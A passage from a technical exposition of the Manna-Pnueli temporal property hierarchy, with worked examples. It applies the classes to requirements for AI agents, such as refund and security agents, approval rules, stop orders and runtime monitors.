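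Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, sort requirements by how often a good thing has to occur: always, at least once, infinitely many times, or continuously from some point on. Boolean combinations of these four kinds add two more classes. They wanted the list to help people find gaps in a specification by asking, for each class, whether the system needs a requirement of that kind. *The Safety-Progress Classification* (Chang, Manna and Pnueli, 1993) uses the name that is still in use, which refers to the safety class and the five progress classes.

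The finer distinctions matter mainly for agents with no planned end, such as a service desk. A run that has ended repeats its last state forever, so for that run G F reply and F G reply both mean that the last state contains a reply.

### Four ways to build a property from prefixes

Let Φ be any set of non-empty prefixes. Manna and Pnueli define four operators that turn Φ into a property of infinite runs:

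- A(Φ) contains the runs whose prefixes are all in Φ.
- E(Φ) contains the runs with at least one prefix in Φ.
- R(Φ) contains the runs with infinitely many prefixes in Φ.
- P(Φ) contains the runs whose prefixes are all in Φ, with at most finitely many exceptions.

A property is a safety property if it equals A(Φ) for some Φ, a guarantee property if it equals E(Φ), a recurrence property if it equals R(Φ), and a persistence property if it equals P(Φ). This definition of safety agrees with the earlier one, because Φ can be the set of prefixes that are not bad.

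For example, call a prefix clear if every request in it has a reply in the same step or a later one, and let Φ be the set of clear prefixes. A(Φ) requires that every request get a reply in the same step. E(Φ) requires a reply at some point only if the run opens with a request, because otherwise the first state is already a clear prefix. R(Φ) is the reply rule, "every request eventually gets a reply". P(Φ) requires that, from some point on, no request remain unanswered at the end of a step.

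In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) revived the four operators for AI planning and wrote them as the quantifiers ∀, ∃, ∀∃ and ∃∀ over prefixes. They show that a single finite automaton that recognizes Φ is enough for all four. For clear prefixes, this is the automaton with the states "clear" and "waiting". For A(Φ), "waiting" becomes a trap, a state the automaton can never leave, so a single "waiting" prefix violates the requirement. For E(Φ), "clear" becomes the trap, so the requirement is met once any prefix is clear. E(Φ) also needs a separate start state, because the empty prefix doesn't count. The transitions stay the same for R(Φ), which requires infinitely many visits to "clear", and for P(Φ), which allows only finitely many visits to "waiting".

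The operators also have counterparts in temporal logic. The truth of a past formula depends only on the present position and earlier ones, so a prefix determines whether the formula is true at the prefix's last position. For example, O auth ("once auth") is true if a check takes place now or took place earlier. If the past formula p is true at the last position of exactly the prefixes in Φ, the four properties are G p, F p, G F p and F G p. The identity rule becomes G (refund → O auth), which requires a check at or before every refund.

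### Opposites and combinations

A run falls outside A(Φ) exactly when one of its prefixes lies outside Φ. The negation of a safety property is therefore a guarantee property, and vice versa. For instance, a bad prefix for the identity rule is a good prefix for "at some point the agent pays an unchecked refund". Similarly, the negation of a recurrence property is a persistence property, and vice versa. If there are not infinitely many replies, then from some point on there are none.

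Each of the four classes is closed under union and intersection. For example, requiring a service desk to reply infinitely often and to check identities infinitely often intersects two recurrence properties. To show that the result is also a recurrence property, Manna and Pnueli count the prefixes that end in the first check after a reply. A run has infinitely many of these exactly when it has infinitely many replies and infinitely many checks. Counting the steps at which both events occur would not work, because they may never share a step.

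An obligation property, a technical term that doesn't refer to duties in general, is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties. For example, F refund → F auth requires an agent that ever pays a refund to check the customer's identity at some point, before or after. This is equivalent to G ¬refund ∨ F auth, the disjunction of a safety property and a guarantee property. It isn't a safety property, because a check could still follow any refund. It isn't a guarantee property either, because a run with no refund and no check satisfies it without ever reaching a good prefix. Obligation properties are common in practice. Duret-Lutz and colleagues found at least 262 of them among 959 specifications from a competition for tools that generate programs from temporal logic.

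A reactivity property is a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence properties. An example is G F req → G F reply, which means that if requests keep coming forever, so do replies. This is weaker than the reply rule, because the agent may ignore any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli add that no sensible program could take advantage of this by waiting to see whether the requests go on forever. The program has to try to answer every request, but the requirement still holds if it fails finitely many times.

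| Class | Canonical formula (p, q: past formulas) | Refund-agent example | Borel level | Deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | ¬refund W auth | closed | rejects only by entering a trap |
| Guarantee | F p | ¬refund U auth | open | accepts only by entering a trap |
| Obligation | conjunction of formulas G p ∨ F q | F refund → F auth | both Gδ and Fσ | weak |
| Recurrence | G F p | G (req → F reply) | Gδ | Büchi |
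| Persistence | F G p | F G ¬refund | Fσ | co-Büchi |
| Reactivity | conjunction of formulas G F p ∨ F G q | G F req → G F reply | Boolean combination of Gδ sets | Streett |

The guarantee row contains ¬refund U auth, which is neither a safety nor a liveness property. It is a guarantee property because any prefix that ends in an auth check with no earlier refund is a good prefix.

The Borel levels extend the topological description of safety and liveness. A Gδ set is the intersection of countably many open sets, and an Fσ set is the union of countably many closed sets. (The letters G and F in these names are unrelated to the temporal operators.) The property G F reply is a Gδ set because it is the intersection of the open sets "at least one reply", "at least two replies", and so on. The property F G ¬refund is an Fσ set because it is the union, over all n, of the closed sets "no refund after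 step n".

The automata differ only in how they accept a run. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) lists which types correspond to which classes. In a weak automaton, any states that can reach one another are either all accepting or all rejecting. A co-Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits rejecting states only finitely often. A Streett automaton, which Manna and Pnueli use for reactivity, has a list of pairs of state sets. For every pair, the run must either visit the first set infinitely often or stay inside the second from some point on.

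The classes contain one another as follows, with each class including everything below it:

```
              reactivity
             /          \
     recurrence      persistence
             \          /
              obligation
             /          \
         safety       guarantee
```

The inclusions hold even though F done requires one event and G F p requires infinitely many. Once the case closes, O done ("the case has closed at some time") stays true forever, so F done is equivalent to both G F (O done) and F G (O done). The same method works for safety, because "no refund so far" is true at infinitely many steps exactly when it is true at all of them.

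The safety and guarantee classes also overlap. They share requirements that can be decided after a fixed number of steps, such as X reply, "the agent replies at the second step". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) calls these properties finitary.

### Why the reply rule is a recurrence property

The reply rule, G (req → F reply), doesn't have the form G F p, so we need an argument to establish its class. We claim that it equals R(Φ), where Φ is again the set of clear prefixes.

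Suppose a run satisfies the rule, and pick any step. If the prefix up to that step isn't clear, its latest request is still unanswered, so a reply must come at some later step. A reply answers every request up to and including its own step, so the prefix that ends in this reply is clear. So for every step, some clear prefix ends at or after it, and the run therefore has infinitely many clear prefixes. Conversely, suppose infinitely many prefixes of a run are clear, and take any request in the run. Some clear prefix is long enough to include the request, so it also includes a reply to it.

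Manna and Pnueli express the same fact as a formula: infinitely often, no request has arrived since the last reply.

### Why "refunds eventually stop" is not a recurrence property

The proposition ok holds at exactly the steps without a refund, so F G ok requires refunds to stop eventually. If F G ok were a recurrence property, it would equal R(Φ) for some set Φ.

1. The run in which every step is ok satisfies F G ok, so it has a prefix in Φ. Call this prefix α₁.
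2. Let a refund follow α₁, and after it only ok steps. This run also satisfies F G ok, so infinitely many of its prefixes are in Φ. Choose one that is long enough to include the refund, and call it α₂.
3. Let another refund follow α₂, and after it only ok steps. Choose α₃ in the same way, and continue forever.

Each prefix extends the one before it, so together they describe a single infinite run. Infinitely many of this run's prefixes (α₁, α₂, α₃, …) are in Φ, so the run is in R(Φ). But it contains infinitely many refunds, so it violates F G ok. Therefore no set Φ can work, however complicated. The same argument explains why no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy F G ok. If one did, Φ could be the set of prefixes that lead it to an accepting state.

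However, starting with F G does not settle a formula's class. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues point out in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) that F G F a is equivalent to G F a. For example, "from some point on, another reply always comes eventually" means only that replies come infinitely often, so it is a recurrence property.

For a property given by a deterministic automaton, Manna and Pnueli turn such arguments into mechanical tests, based on Klaus Wagner's 1979 work. A cycle is a set of states that the automaton can go round forever, and it is accepting if the automaton accepts a run that does so.

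- The property is a recurrence property if every cycle that contains an accepting cycle is also accepting.
- It is a persistence property if every cycle inside an accepting cycle is also accepting.

An automaton for F G ok can have two states, "quiet" after an ok step and "paying" after a refund. The cycle that stays in "quiet" is accepting, but the larger cycle through both states is rejecting, so the property fails the recurrence test. In the automaton for the reply rule, every cycle that contains an accepting cycle passes through "clear" and is therefore accepting, so the rule passes the recurrence test. It fails the persistence test because the accepting cycle through "clear" and "waiting" contains the rejecting cycle that stays in "waiting". The reply rule therefore does not belong to any class below recurrence.

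### Why obligation is the overlap of recurrence and persistence

Every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property, because both classes contain all safety and guarantee properties and are closed under union and intersection. The two cycle tests imply the converse, that every property in both classes is an obligation property.

Suppose a property passes both the recurrence and persistence tests, and the automaton's states are grouped so that two states share a group if each can reach the other. If a group contains an accepting cycle, the whole group is a cycle containing it, so the whole group is accepting by the recurrence test. Every other cycle in the group lies inside this one, so they are all accepting by the persistence test. The cycles in each group are therefore either all accepting or all rejecting, which means the automaton is weak.

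A run can leave a group but never return to it, so every run eventually stays in one group. "The run reaches this group" is a guarantee property, and "the run never goes beyond this group" is a safety property. The automaton accepts a run exactly when both hold for some accepting group, and this condition is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties.

Manna and Pnueli state the result for all properties, but the argument requires the automaton to have finitely many groups. *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables* states more carefully that weak deterministic automata accept exactly those properties in the overlap that some finite automaton can define. These include every property in the overlap that an LTL formula can express.

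The requirement "the first reply comes at some step n, and the number of refunds after it is odd and at most n" falls outside that range. An observer who counts refunds can say after each prefix whether the requirement holds so far. This verdict changes only finitely often on any one run, so the requirement is both a recurrence and a persistence property. But n can be arbitrarily large, so no single limit on the number of changes covers all runs, whereas a finite combination of safety and guarantee properties always has such a limit.

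### Ladders inside obligation and reactivity

The number of changes also divides the obligation class into levels. A property is on level k if it can be expressed as a conjunction of k formulas of the form G p ∨ F q. Each level strictly contains the one below it.

The property F refund → F auth is on level 1. Suppose the shop adds that if a stop order ever arrives, the case must close at some point, F stop → F done. The conjunction of the two properties is on level 2. An idle agent satisfies it. If the agent then issues a refund, it is out of compliance until the check is done. If a stop order then arrives, it is out of compliance again until the case is closed. Compliance can thus be lost and regained twice, while a level 1 property allows this only once. In Manna and Pnueli's automata for level k, a run can move from bad states back to good ones at most k times.

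Reactivity is similarly divided into levels, according to the number of formulas of the form G F p ∨ F G q in the conjunction. It is the highest class needed for LTL requirements, because every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of such formulas. Manna and Pnueli note that the higher levels rarely cause trouble in verification. A specification is already a list of requirements, and a verifier can prove each conjunct separately.

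Rewriting a formula into this normal form used to be impractical. Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2023), in *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*, trace the theorem to a 1985 paper by Orna Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Lenore Zuck. The procedures that followed converted formulas to automata, then to regular expressions, and then back to formulas, and no fixed tower of exponentials could bound the length of the result. Esparza and colleagues rewrite the formula directly, for a related normal form without past operators, and the result is at most exponentially longer than the original. Weinhuber and colleagues show how to translate this normal form into the prefix quantifiers of Aminof and colleagues in linear time. Tools built for finite runs can then be used on requirements about infinite runs.

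### Where fairness belongs

Suppose the refund agent can hand a case to a human whenever an operator is free. Under weak fairness, it must do so eventually if an operator stays free from some point on. Strong fairness requires a handover even if the operator is only free now and then, as long as this happens infinitely often:

- Weak fairness: G F (¬free ∨ handover)
- Strong fairness: G F free → G F handover

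If an operator is free at every other step and the agent never hands anything over, the run violates strong fairness. It still satisfies weak fairness, because the operator is busy infinitely often.

Weak fairness has the form G F p and is a recurrence property. Strong fairness is a reactivity property and belongs to no lower class. On runs without a handover, strong fairness reduces to F G ¬free, which is not a recurrence property for the same reason as F G ok. On runs where an operator is always free, it reduces to G F handover, which is not a persistence property. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, calls weak fairness and strong fairness by their older names, justice and compassion.

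Aminof and colleagues give a version for actions with uncertain results. If the payment tool sometimes succeeds and sometimes times out, a planner may assume that if an agent calls it infinitely often, the agent will see each result infinitely often. This assumption rules out a tool that times out forever. It is a conjunction of formulas, one for each possible result, and each has the same form as strong fairness. A program with many actions usually needs a fairness condition for each, so its full fairness assumption is also a reactivity property, possibly one high up the ladder.

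### How the hierarchy relates to safety and liveness

Manna and Pnueli claim that their classification and the division into safety and liveness are "in some sense" orthogonal, meaning that a property's place in one doesn't determine its place in the other. They call a liveness property from a progress class a live member of that class. All five progress classes have live members:

- Guarantee: F done
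- Obligation: F refund → F auth
- Recurrence: G (req → F reply)
- Persistence: F G ¬refund
- Reactivity: G F req → G F reply

All five classes also contain properties that are not live. In the guarantee class, ¬refund U auth is one example. In each of the other four, adding the identity rule to the live example gives one, because an unchecked refund is then a bad prefix and the combined property is still in the class.

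An auditor can use the two classifications to answer different questions. If a requirement is a liveness property, no finite log can prove a breach. If it is a guarantee property, a finite log can prove compliance whenever the agent complies. F done is both, so a log can prove compliance but never a breach. For ¬refund U auth, a log can prove either. For the reply rule, a log cannot prove a breach, because a reply may still come, and it cannot prove compliance, because another request may also come.

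In the decomposition theorem, the liveness part of a property contains every run that satisfies the property and every run with a bad prefix. Having a bad prefix is a guarantee property, and every progress class is closed under union with guarantee properties, so the liveness part of a property in any progress class is a liveness property in the same class. For example, ¬refund U auth is a guarantee property, and so is its liveness part, which was F (auth ∨ refund).

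The words "in some sense" are needed because the safety class doesn't fit. Its only live member is the property that contains every run.

### How a program finds the class of a formula

Whether a program can monitor or enforce a requirement depends on the requirement's class, so software that computes the class is useful. The simplest method uses only the nesting of the temporal operators. Formulas built with F and U require something to happen within a finite time, while those built with G and W hold unless something violates them. The method assumes that negation appears only directly before event names, and it ignores X, which doesn't affect the class.

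- A formula with only G and W is a safety property, as Sistla proved.
- A formula with only F and U is a guarantee property.
- If G and W occur only outside F and U, as in G (¬req ∨ F reply), the formula is a recurrence property.
- If F and U occur only outside G and W, as in F G ¬refund, it is a persistence property.

This test is quick but can place a formula too high. For example, done U G done mixes both kinds of operator and looks like persistence, but it is equivalent to G done, a safety property. As Esparza and colleagues recount, every LTL property has a formula that shows its true class, but finding that formula is a separate problem.

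Determining a property's exact class requires an automaton. According to *An Effective Property of $\omega$-Rational Functions* (2018), Lawrence Landweber showed in 1969 that a procedure can decide whether a property given by a finite automaton is open, closed, Gδ or Fσ. These sets correspond to guarantee, safety, recurrence and persistence, respectively. Spot, a free software library for temporal logic and automata, has a command for such tests, described in its guide *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*. For a U b, the command returns "guarantee", the most precise class, and it can also list the larger classes that contain the formula.

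To test for obligation, Spot translates the formula into an automaton, converts it into a weak deterministic one, and checks whether both accept the same runs. The conversion preserves the property only if it is an obligation property, so a mismatch means that the formula belongs in a higher class. Spot's *Algorithms related to the temporal hierarchy* describes this test and two alternatives. The test for recurrence requires the most computation. In one version, Spot builds a deterministic automaton with a more general acceptance condition and then tries to turn it into a deterministic Büchi automaton. To test for persistence, Spot can apply the recurrence test to the formula's negation, because a formula is a persistence property exactly when its negation is a recurrence property. A separate function tests for liveness, since a formula's class alone doesn't determine whether it is a liveness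 property.

In the guide's demonstration, Spot sorts 200 random formulas over two events. Of these, 149 are safety or guarantee properties, including 59 that are both, and only 6 belong to no class below reactivity. Random formulas poorly represent what people require, however. In a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns, the largest groups are safety and recurrence.

Spot cannot always rewrite a formula into one that shows its class. A designer who learns that a complicated requirement is a safety property may still have to find the simpler wording by hand.

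## Which class common agent requirements fall into

Most requirements that people write for agents are short enough to classify by hand. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check an agent's plan against such requirements before any tool runs. They tested their system on seven rules for a security operations centre agent that reads intrusion alerts and can isolate a host (cut a suspect computer off from the network). They also wrote ten templates for turning a user's instructions into formulas. Several rows of the table below follow their rules and templates.

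In the formulas, bad means any forbidden action, call means any tool call, and halted means a state in which the agent takes no actions.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only tools on the allow-list | G ¬unlisted | Safety | Nothing can undo a call to another tool |
| No deletion before approval | ¬delete W approve | Safety | An unapproved deletion ends a bad prefix |
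| At most two payments | G (pay → X G (pay → X G ¬pay)) | Safety | A third payment ends a bad prefix |
| No isolation right after a scan | G (scan → X ¬isolate) | Safety | The step after the scan decides |
| No tool calls after a stop order | G (stop → G ¬call) | Safety | The first such call ends a bad prefix |
| Finish the task | F done | Guarantee | One done entry proves compliance |
| Confirm the host, and don't isolate it before that | ¬isolate U confirm | Guarantee | A confirmation with no earlier isolation proves compliance |
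| Finish with no forbidden action | F done ∧ G ¬bad | Obligation | It joins a guarantee property to a safety property |
| Answer every request | G (req → F reply) | Recurrence | Another request can always arrive |
| Delete a key after using it | G (usekey → F delkey) | Recurrence | It has the same form as the reply rule |
| Halt after a stop order | G (stop → F halted) | Recurrence | The agent may restart and receive another order |
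| Report for ever | G F report | Recurrence | No finite number of reports is enough |
| Settle into correct behaviour | F G ok | Persistence | The agent may make any finite number of errors |
| Keep serving if demand keeps coming | G F req → G F reply | Reactivity | With constant requests it means G F reply, and with no replies it means F G ¬req |

The limit in the payment rule can be any number, and it can apply to tokens instead of payments. If each state records the tokens used so far, a budget of 10,000 can be written as G (tokens ≤ 10,000).

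Nikolaou and colleagues describe one rule as "Confirm host before isolation", which sounds like a safety property. But they write it with U instead of W, so the agent must confirm the host even if it isolates nothing. This makes no difference in their test scenario, because another rule requires the agent to isolate the host at some point.

### Modelling choices that change the class

"Finish with no forbidden action" is an obligation property because the agent can still take a forbidden action after closing the case. If closing the case ends the run, this cannot happen. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses this fact for an agent that must reach a goal on a grid while avoiding bombs. The original formula is G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. Since runs stop at the goal and the goal is never a bomb, ¬bomb U goal has the same effect. This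 second formula is a guarantee property, so the log of a successful run proves compliance. For the refund agent, the corresponding formula is ¬bad U done, provided the closing step itself contains nothing forbidden. If a shop lets the agent reopen cases, the requirement remains an obligation property.

The class of "halt after a stop order" depends on whether the agent can restart. If it can, a halt must follow each stop order. The run stop, halted, req, stop, refund, refund, … breaks the rule because no halt follows the second stop order. If halting is permanent, a single halt satisfies the rule for every stop order, earlier or later, and the rule reduces to G ¬stop ∨ F halted. This is an obligation property, with the same form as F refund → F auth. A log that contains halted is then enough to establish compliance.

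A designer who cannot assume that halting is permanent might require it with G (stop → F G halted), a persistence property which says that after a stop order the agent eventually halts for good. Nobody can then prove compliance or a breach from a log. It is better to keep G (stop → F halted) and ban restarts with a separate safety rule, G (halted → X halted). The two rules together form an obligation property, and a restart would at least be visible in a log.

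The phrase "before you finish" also affects the class. One policy in the CaMeLoT paper requires that the agent's incident ticket be "resolved or escalated to the incident response team before you finish". Nikolaou and colleagues call this liveness and formalize it as "every open ticket is eventually closed", a recurrence property. Read literally, the policy only forbids finishing while a ticket is open, which is a safety property. The two readings differ only on runs that never finish. An agent that keeps working forever and never closes an open ticket violates the recurrence property but not the safety property.

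*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies the same idea to an in-car assistant. The assistant submits a draft of its actions, and a checker works out which other actions the policy requires, such as closing two windows. The checker approves the draft only if nothing is missing, so a required follow-up becomes a condition it can test at the moment of approval.

The class of "cause no harm" depends on what we choose to record in the states. If every harmful event appears in the run, the requirement is G ¬harm, a safety property, even if the record of the harm arrives late. Suppose the refund agent pays a thief, and the fraud enters the log only when the bank reports it three weeks later. The log up to and including that report is a bad prefix, so we can detect the breach, but it is too late to stop the refund.

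Logs of an agent's own actions often don't record harm, so designers use a list of forbidden actions instead. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a list misses required actions that the agent fails to take. For example, an agent may have good reason to use a secret key but then fail to remove it, which leaves the key exposed even though the agent did nothing forbidden. In a test of coding agents, 56.92% of the runs by the model GLM-5.3 left a required action undone, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. Once "cause no harm" covers omissions, it includes recurrence properties, such as the rule that every key used must later be deleted, and an unfinished log can't prove a breach of those. If the log also shows when an intruder reads the key, the harm is a visible event and the requirement is a safety property again.

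Some harmful actions never appear in the log that a monitor checks. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that use third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. The monitor observes only tool calls, so it misses whatever happens inside an opaque script. Two runs can then produce the same log although only one of them is harmful, and no formula about the log can distinguish them. The designer has to choose between a rule that blocks some harmless runs, such as a ban on opaque scripts, and a rule that allows some harmful ones.

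### Thirty published properties for agent systems

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) offers a larger test of the classification. It models a host agent that splits a user's task into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents and tools. It states 16 properties of the host agent and 14 of the sub-task life cycle.

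Their formulas use computation tree logic (CTL), which puts A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here") before each temporal operator. If a formula contains only A, we can drop each A to get an LTL formula with the same meaning. Here is a sample, with shortened event names.

| Requirement | Their label | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt eventually gets a response | Liveness | G (req → F reply) | Recurrence |
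| Every prompt leads to clarification or planning | Completeness | G (req → F (clarify ∨ plan)) | Recurrence |
| Every call to another agent gets a response | Fairness | G (call → F response) | Recurrence |
| Every new sub-task eventually ends | Liveness | G (created → F ended) | Recurrence, or guarantee if created occurs only at the start |
| The host calls only validated agents and tools | Safety | G (invoke → validated) | Safety |
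| A sub-task in the error state stays there | Safety | G (error → X error) | Safety |
| A scheduled retry starts at the next step if the policy permits | Transition constraint | G (retry ∧ permitted → X dispatch) | Safety |
| The host can reach a state in which it replies | Reachability | EF reply | Not a property of single runs |

Of the 30 properties, 15 have the form of the reply rule, 13 are safety properties, and 2 are claims about what is possible. The 15 are the 12 labelled liveness, the 1 labelled completeness and the 2 labelled fairness. These labels describe the purpose of a requirement, so they don't determine how anyone could prove, monitor or enforce it.

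The completeness formula is also weaker than the property it is meant to express. Allegrini and colleagues define completeness as the guarantee that the system will find a valid plan if one exists, but a host agent that answers every prompt with another clarifying question satisfies the formula without ever finding a plan.

The fairness properties differ from the liveness properties in who has to fulfil them. The host agent can't make another company's agent respond, so a designer assumes that it will and uses that assumption to prove that users get their replies. A property's role as an assumption is important in the proof but doesn't change its class. The formulas for these fairness properties are also simpler than those for weak and strong fairness.

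The requirement that every new sub-task eventually ends may be only a guarantee property, a lower class than its form suggests. Every sub-task starts in the state "created", and Allegrini and colleagues describe no transition back to that state. If there is none, the requirement triggers only at the start of the run and reduces to F ended.

Classifying the properties also reveals two problems with the formulas. Under one safety property, a sub-task may enter "completed" only from "in progress". But the formula requires the previous state to be "in progress" at every step where the sub-task is completed, not just the step where it becomes completed. A finished run repeats its last state forever, so at the next step the previous state is "completed" and the formula fails. The formula works only if "previous state" means the most recent state that differs from the current one.

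The other problem is a conflict between a liveness property and a safety property. A sub-task in the state "dispatching" must eventually reach "in progress", and a cancelled sub-task must stay cancelled. Allegrini and colleagues let a user cancel a sub-task at various points in its life cycle. If dispatching is one of them, cancelling there satisfies the safety property but leaves no continuation that satisfies the liveness property, so the pair is not machine closed. Adding "cancelled" to the permitted outcomes of dispatching would fix this, as they already do in a similar property about fallbacks.

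### How common each class is

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett) surveys 555 specifications collected in the late 1990s from at least 35 sources, in fields including avionics and databases. Of these, 92% matched one of a few patterns, such as absence (an event never happens) or response (one event always leads to another). Each pattern also has a scope, either the whole run or part of it, such as the stretch between two events.

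Spot includes 55 LTL formulas for these patterns and scopes and can sort them by class:

| Class | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Safety | 37 |
| Recurrence | 12 |
| Obligation | 2 |
| Reactivity | 2 |
| Guarantee | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 |

Two thirds of the patterns are safety properties, but that fraction doesn't account for how often people use each pattern. Response was the most common pattern in the 555 specifications, with 245 cases (44%). Three patterns that give safety properties when they apply to the whole run had a total of 230 cases (41%): 119 of universality (something always holds), 85 of absence and 26 of precedence (one event needs an earlier one). So people wrote about as many response requirements as safety requirements. Some cases fell outside their pattern's usual class. Thirteen universality cases were recurrence properties because they required something to happen infinitely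 often, and eight response cases were safety properties because they required the response at the next step.

Scopes explain much of the difference between the two counts. A requirement that applies only between two events doesn't apply if the second event never comes. Any breach can therefore be detected by the time the second event arrives, so even "every request gets a reply between opening and closing time" is a safety property. Many of the 55 patterns have such scopes, but 80% of the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected applied to the whole run.

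The only persistence pattern is probably in that class by accident, because of how its formula was written. It is meant to express precedence after some event, as in "after a handover to another agent, no refund before a new identity check". The formula, G ¬handover ∨ F (handover ∧ (¬refund W auth)), is true if any one handover satisfies the condition. An agent can therefore take over a case, pay a refund without the identity check and hand the case on, and still comply if the next agent pays nothing. If the formula referred to the first handover, or to every handover, it would be a safety property.

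The published rules for AI agents from 2025 and 2026 are too few for a reliable count, but most of them are safety properties:

- Of the seven security rules in the CaMeLoT paper, four are safety properties, two are guarantee properties and one is a recurrence property.
- *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes five general rules, for deleting data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and controlling devices. Each requires an earlier approval or confirmation, so all five are safety properties.
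- *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language in which a rule lists permitted sequences of tool calls. The system allows a call if the calls so far could still grow into a permitted sequence, so it enforces only the safety closure of the rule. If the rule is "check, refund, notify", the system can block an early refund but can't make the agent notify anyone.
- Li and colleagues treat the rules in skill documents as safety properties of finite runs. They include response rules, which their monitor decides when the run ends.

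These examples probably overstate the share of safety requirements, because people who build tools to block actions tend to publish rules those tools can handle. Half of the properties that Allegrini and colleagues wrote for formal verification have the response form, close to the share in the older survey.

Formulas are a more reliable basis for counting requirements by class than the names papers give them. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" for any temporal-logic formula about a finite plan, which would include F done. "Obligation" is even less reliable. The five approval rules are called obligations although they are safety properties, and Feng and colleagues use the word for required follow-ups.

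### Requirements that are not properties of single runs

If a requirement applies to single runs, a system complies with it whenever each of the system's runs could also have come from some compliant system. This doesn't hold for some important requirements, and none of the six classes applies to them.

One is non-interference, which requires that what people can see not depend on information they aren't allowed to see. Suppose customers must not learn the fraud score that the shop assigns to them. An agent that promises every customer a refund in two days reveals nothing about the score, and neither does an agent that promises every customer a refund in five. A third agent gives the score away by promising two days to customers with a low score and five days to the rest. Each of its runs could have come from one of the other two agents, so the leak appears only when someone compares runs.

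Requirements that compare runs are called hyperproperties. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, names information flow, knowledge and robustness as areas that need them. A limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs is another example. The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs and can express non-interference as follows, where in is what the customer enters and out is what the customer sees:

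∀π ∀π′: (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′)

For any two runs π and π′, the visible outputs must agree for as long as the visible inputs do. You can prove a breach with two finite logs, much as you can prove a breach of a safety property with one. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider extended safety and liveness to hyperproperties, and every hyperproperty is again the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Finkbeiner notes that many hyperproperties can't be expressed in HyperLTL.

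The formula is too strict for agents that choose their words at random, because two runs with the same inputs may differ by chance. *Generalized* non-interference allows such differences. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the visible part of the first with the secret part of the second. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) illustrates it with a journal-style review system. The editor may decide on articles unpredictably but may not use secret information, for instance to enforce a quota of accepted articles. No finite set of logs can prove a breach of this requirement, because the third run may be possible even if it has not occurred yet.

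*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a version of non-interference for AI agents that accounts for randomness and endless runs. It relies on labels that mark data as secret or untrusted and follow the data through the program. Labels allow a safety property to replace the comparison between runs. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues forbid any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Such rules also block harmless runs. Their system, for instance, treats data as untrusted whenever it can't establish the source in advance.

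Claims about what is possible also fail the test. One example is the requirement that the agent be able to hand a case to a human. An agent that never does so violates it, yet each of its runs could have come from an agent that sometimes does. Two of the 30 properties of Allegrini and colleagues are of this kind. They describe one as "It is always possible to reach a state in which the Host Agent replies", but its formula, EF reply, requires only that some run from the start contain a reply. An agent that replies in one run and gets stuck in all the others satisfies it. The formula that matches their description is AG EF reply. Their first property, that every prompt gets a response, already implies EF reply as long as a prompt can arrive.

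An LTL tool can still check EF reply indirectly by testing the opposite claim, G ¬reply. Any run that violates this claim shows that a reply is possible. This method doesn't work for AG EF reply or the CaMeLoT template "after a, b remains possible", because these concern what remains possible at every point in a run.

Even a complete list of a system's runs may not settle whether an action always remains possible. Suppose one agent waits after a complaint and can hand the case over at any step. A second agent makes a hidden choice when the complaint arrives, either to behave like the first or to wait forever. Both agents have the same runs, since the first may also wait forever, but only the first can hand the case over at every waiting step. To tell them apart, we need the tree of states and choices behind the runs, which branching-time logics such as CTL describe.

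*SENTINEL* (2025) builds a partial tree of this kind from sampled runs of robots and other embodied agents and checks CTL formulas on it. If the tree contains a state in which the robot has put down a knife, such a state is reachable. If the tree contains no such state, an unsampled run may still reach one.

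## Proving a requirement before the agent runs

Proving that every run of an agent meets a requirement means reasoning about the program that produces the runs. Safety and liveness properties need different arguments, and we can make both for a small workflow that handles one refund request.

The workflow's state records the stage (ask, pay, answer or closed), how many tries the customer has left to prove their identity, whether the agent has checked the identity, and whether the agent has paid. The workflow starts in the ask stage with three tries left, and the agent has neither checked the identity nor paid.

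| Step | Possible at | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The check succeeds | ask | The identity counts as checked, tries are set to 0, and the stage becomes pay |
| The check fails | ask | The customer loses one try, and the stage becomes answer if none is left |
| The payment goes through | pay | The refund counts as paid, and the stage becomes answer |
| The payment tool times out | pay | Nothing changes |
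| The agent replies | answer | The stage becomes closed |
| The case stays closed | closed | Nothing changes |

A customer who sends nothing for a day fails the check, so the agent never waits forever at the first stage. The four variables allow 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations, but runs reach only 8 of them.

### An invariant for the identity rule

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a run can reach. To prove one, we show that it is true at the start and that every step preserves it. It then holds at every position of every run, by induction. Manna and Pnueli point out that we only have to prove those two facts and never have to carry out the induction ourselves.

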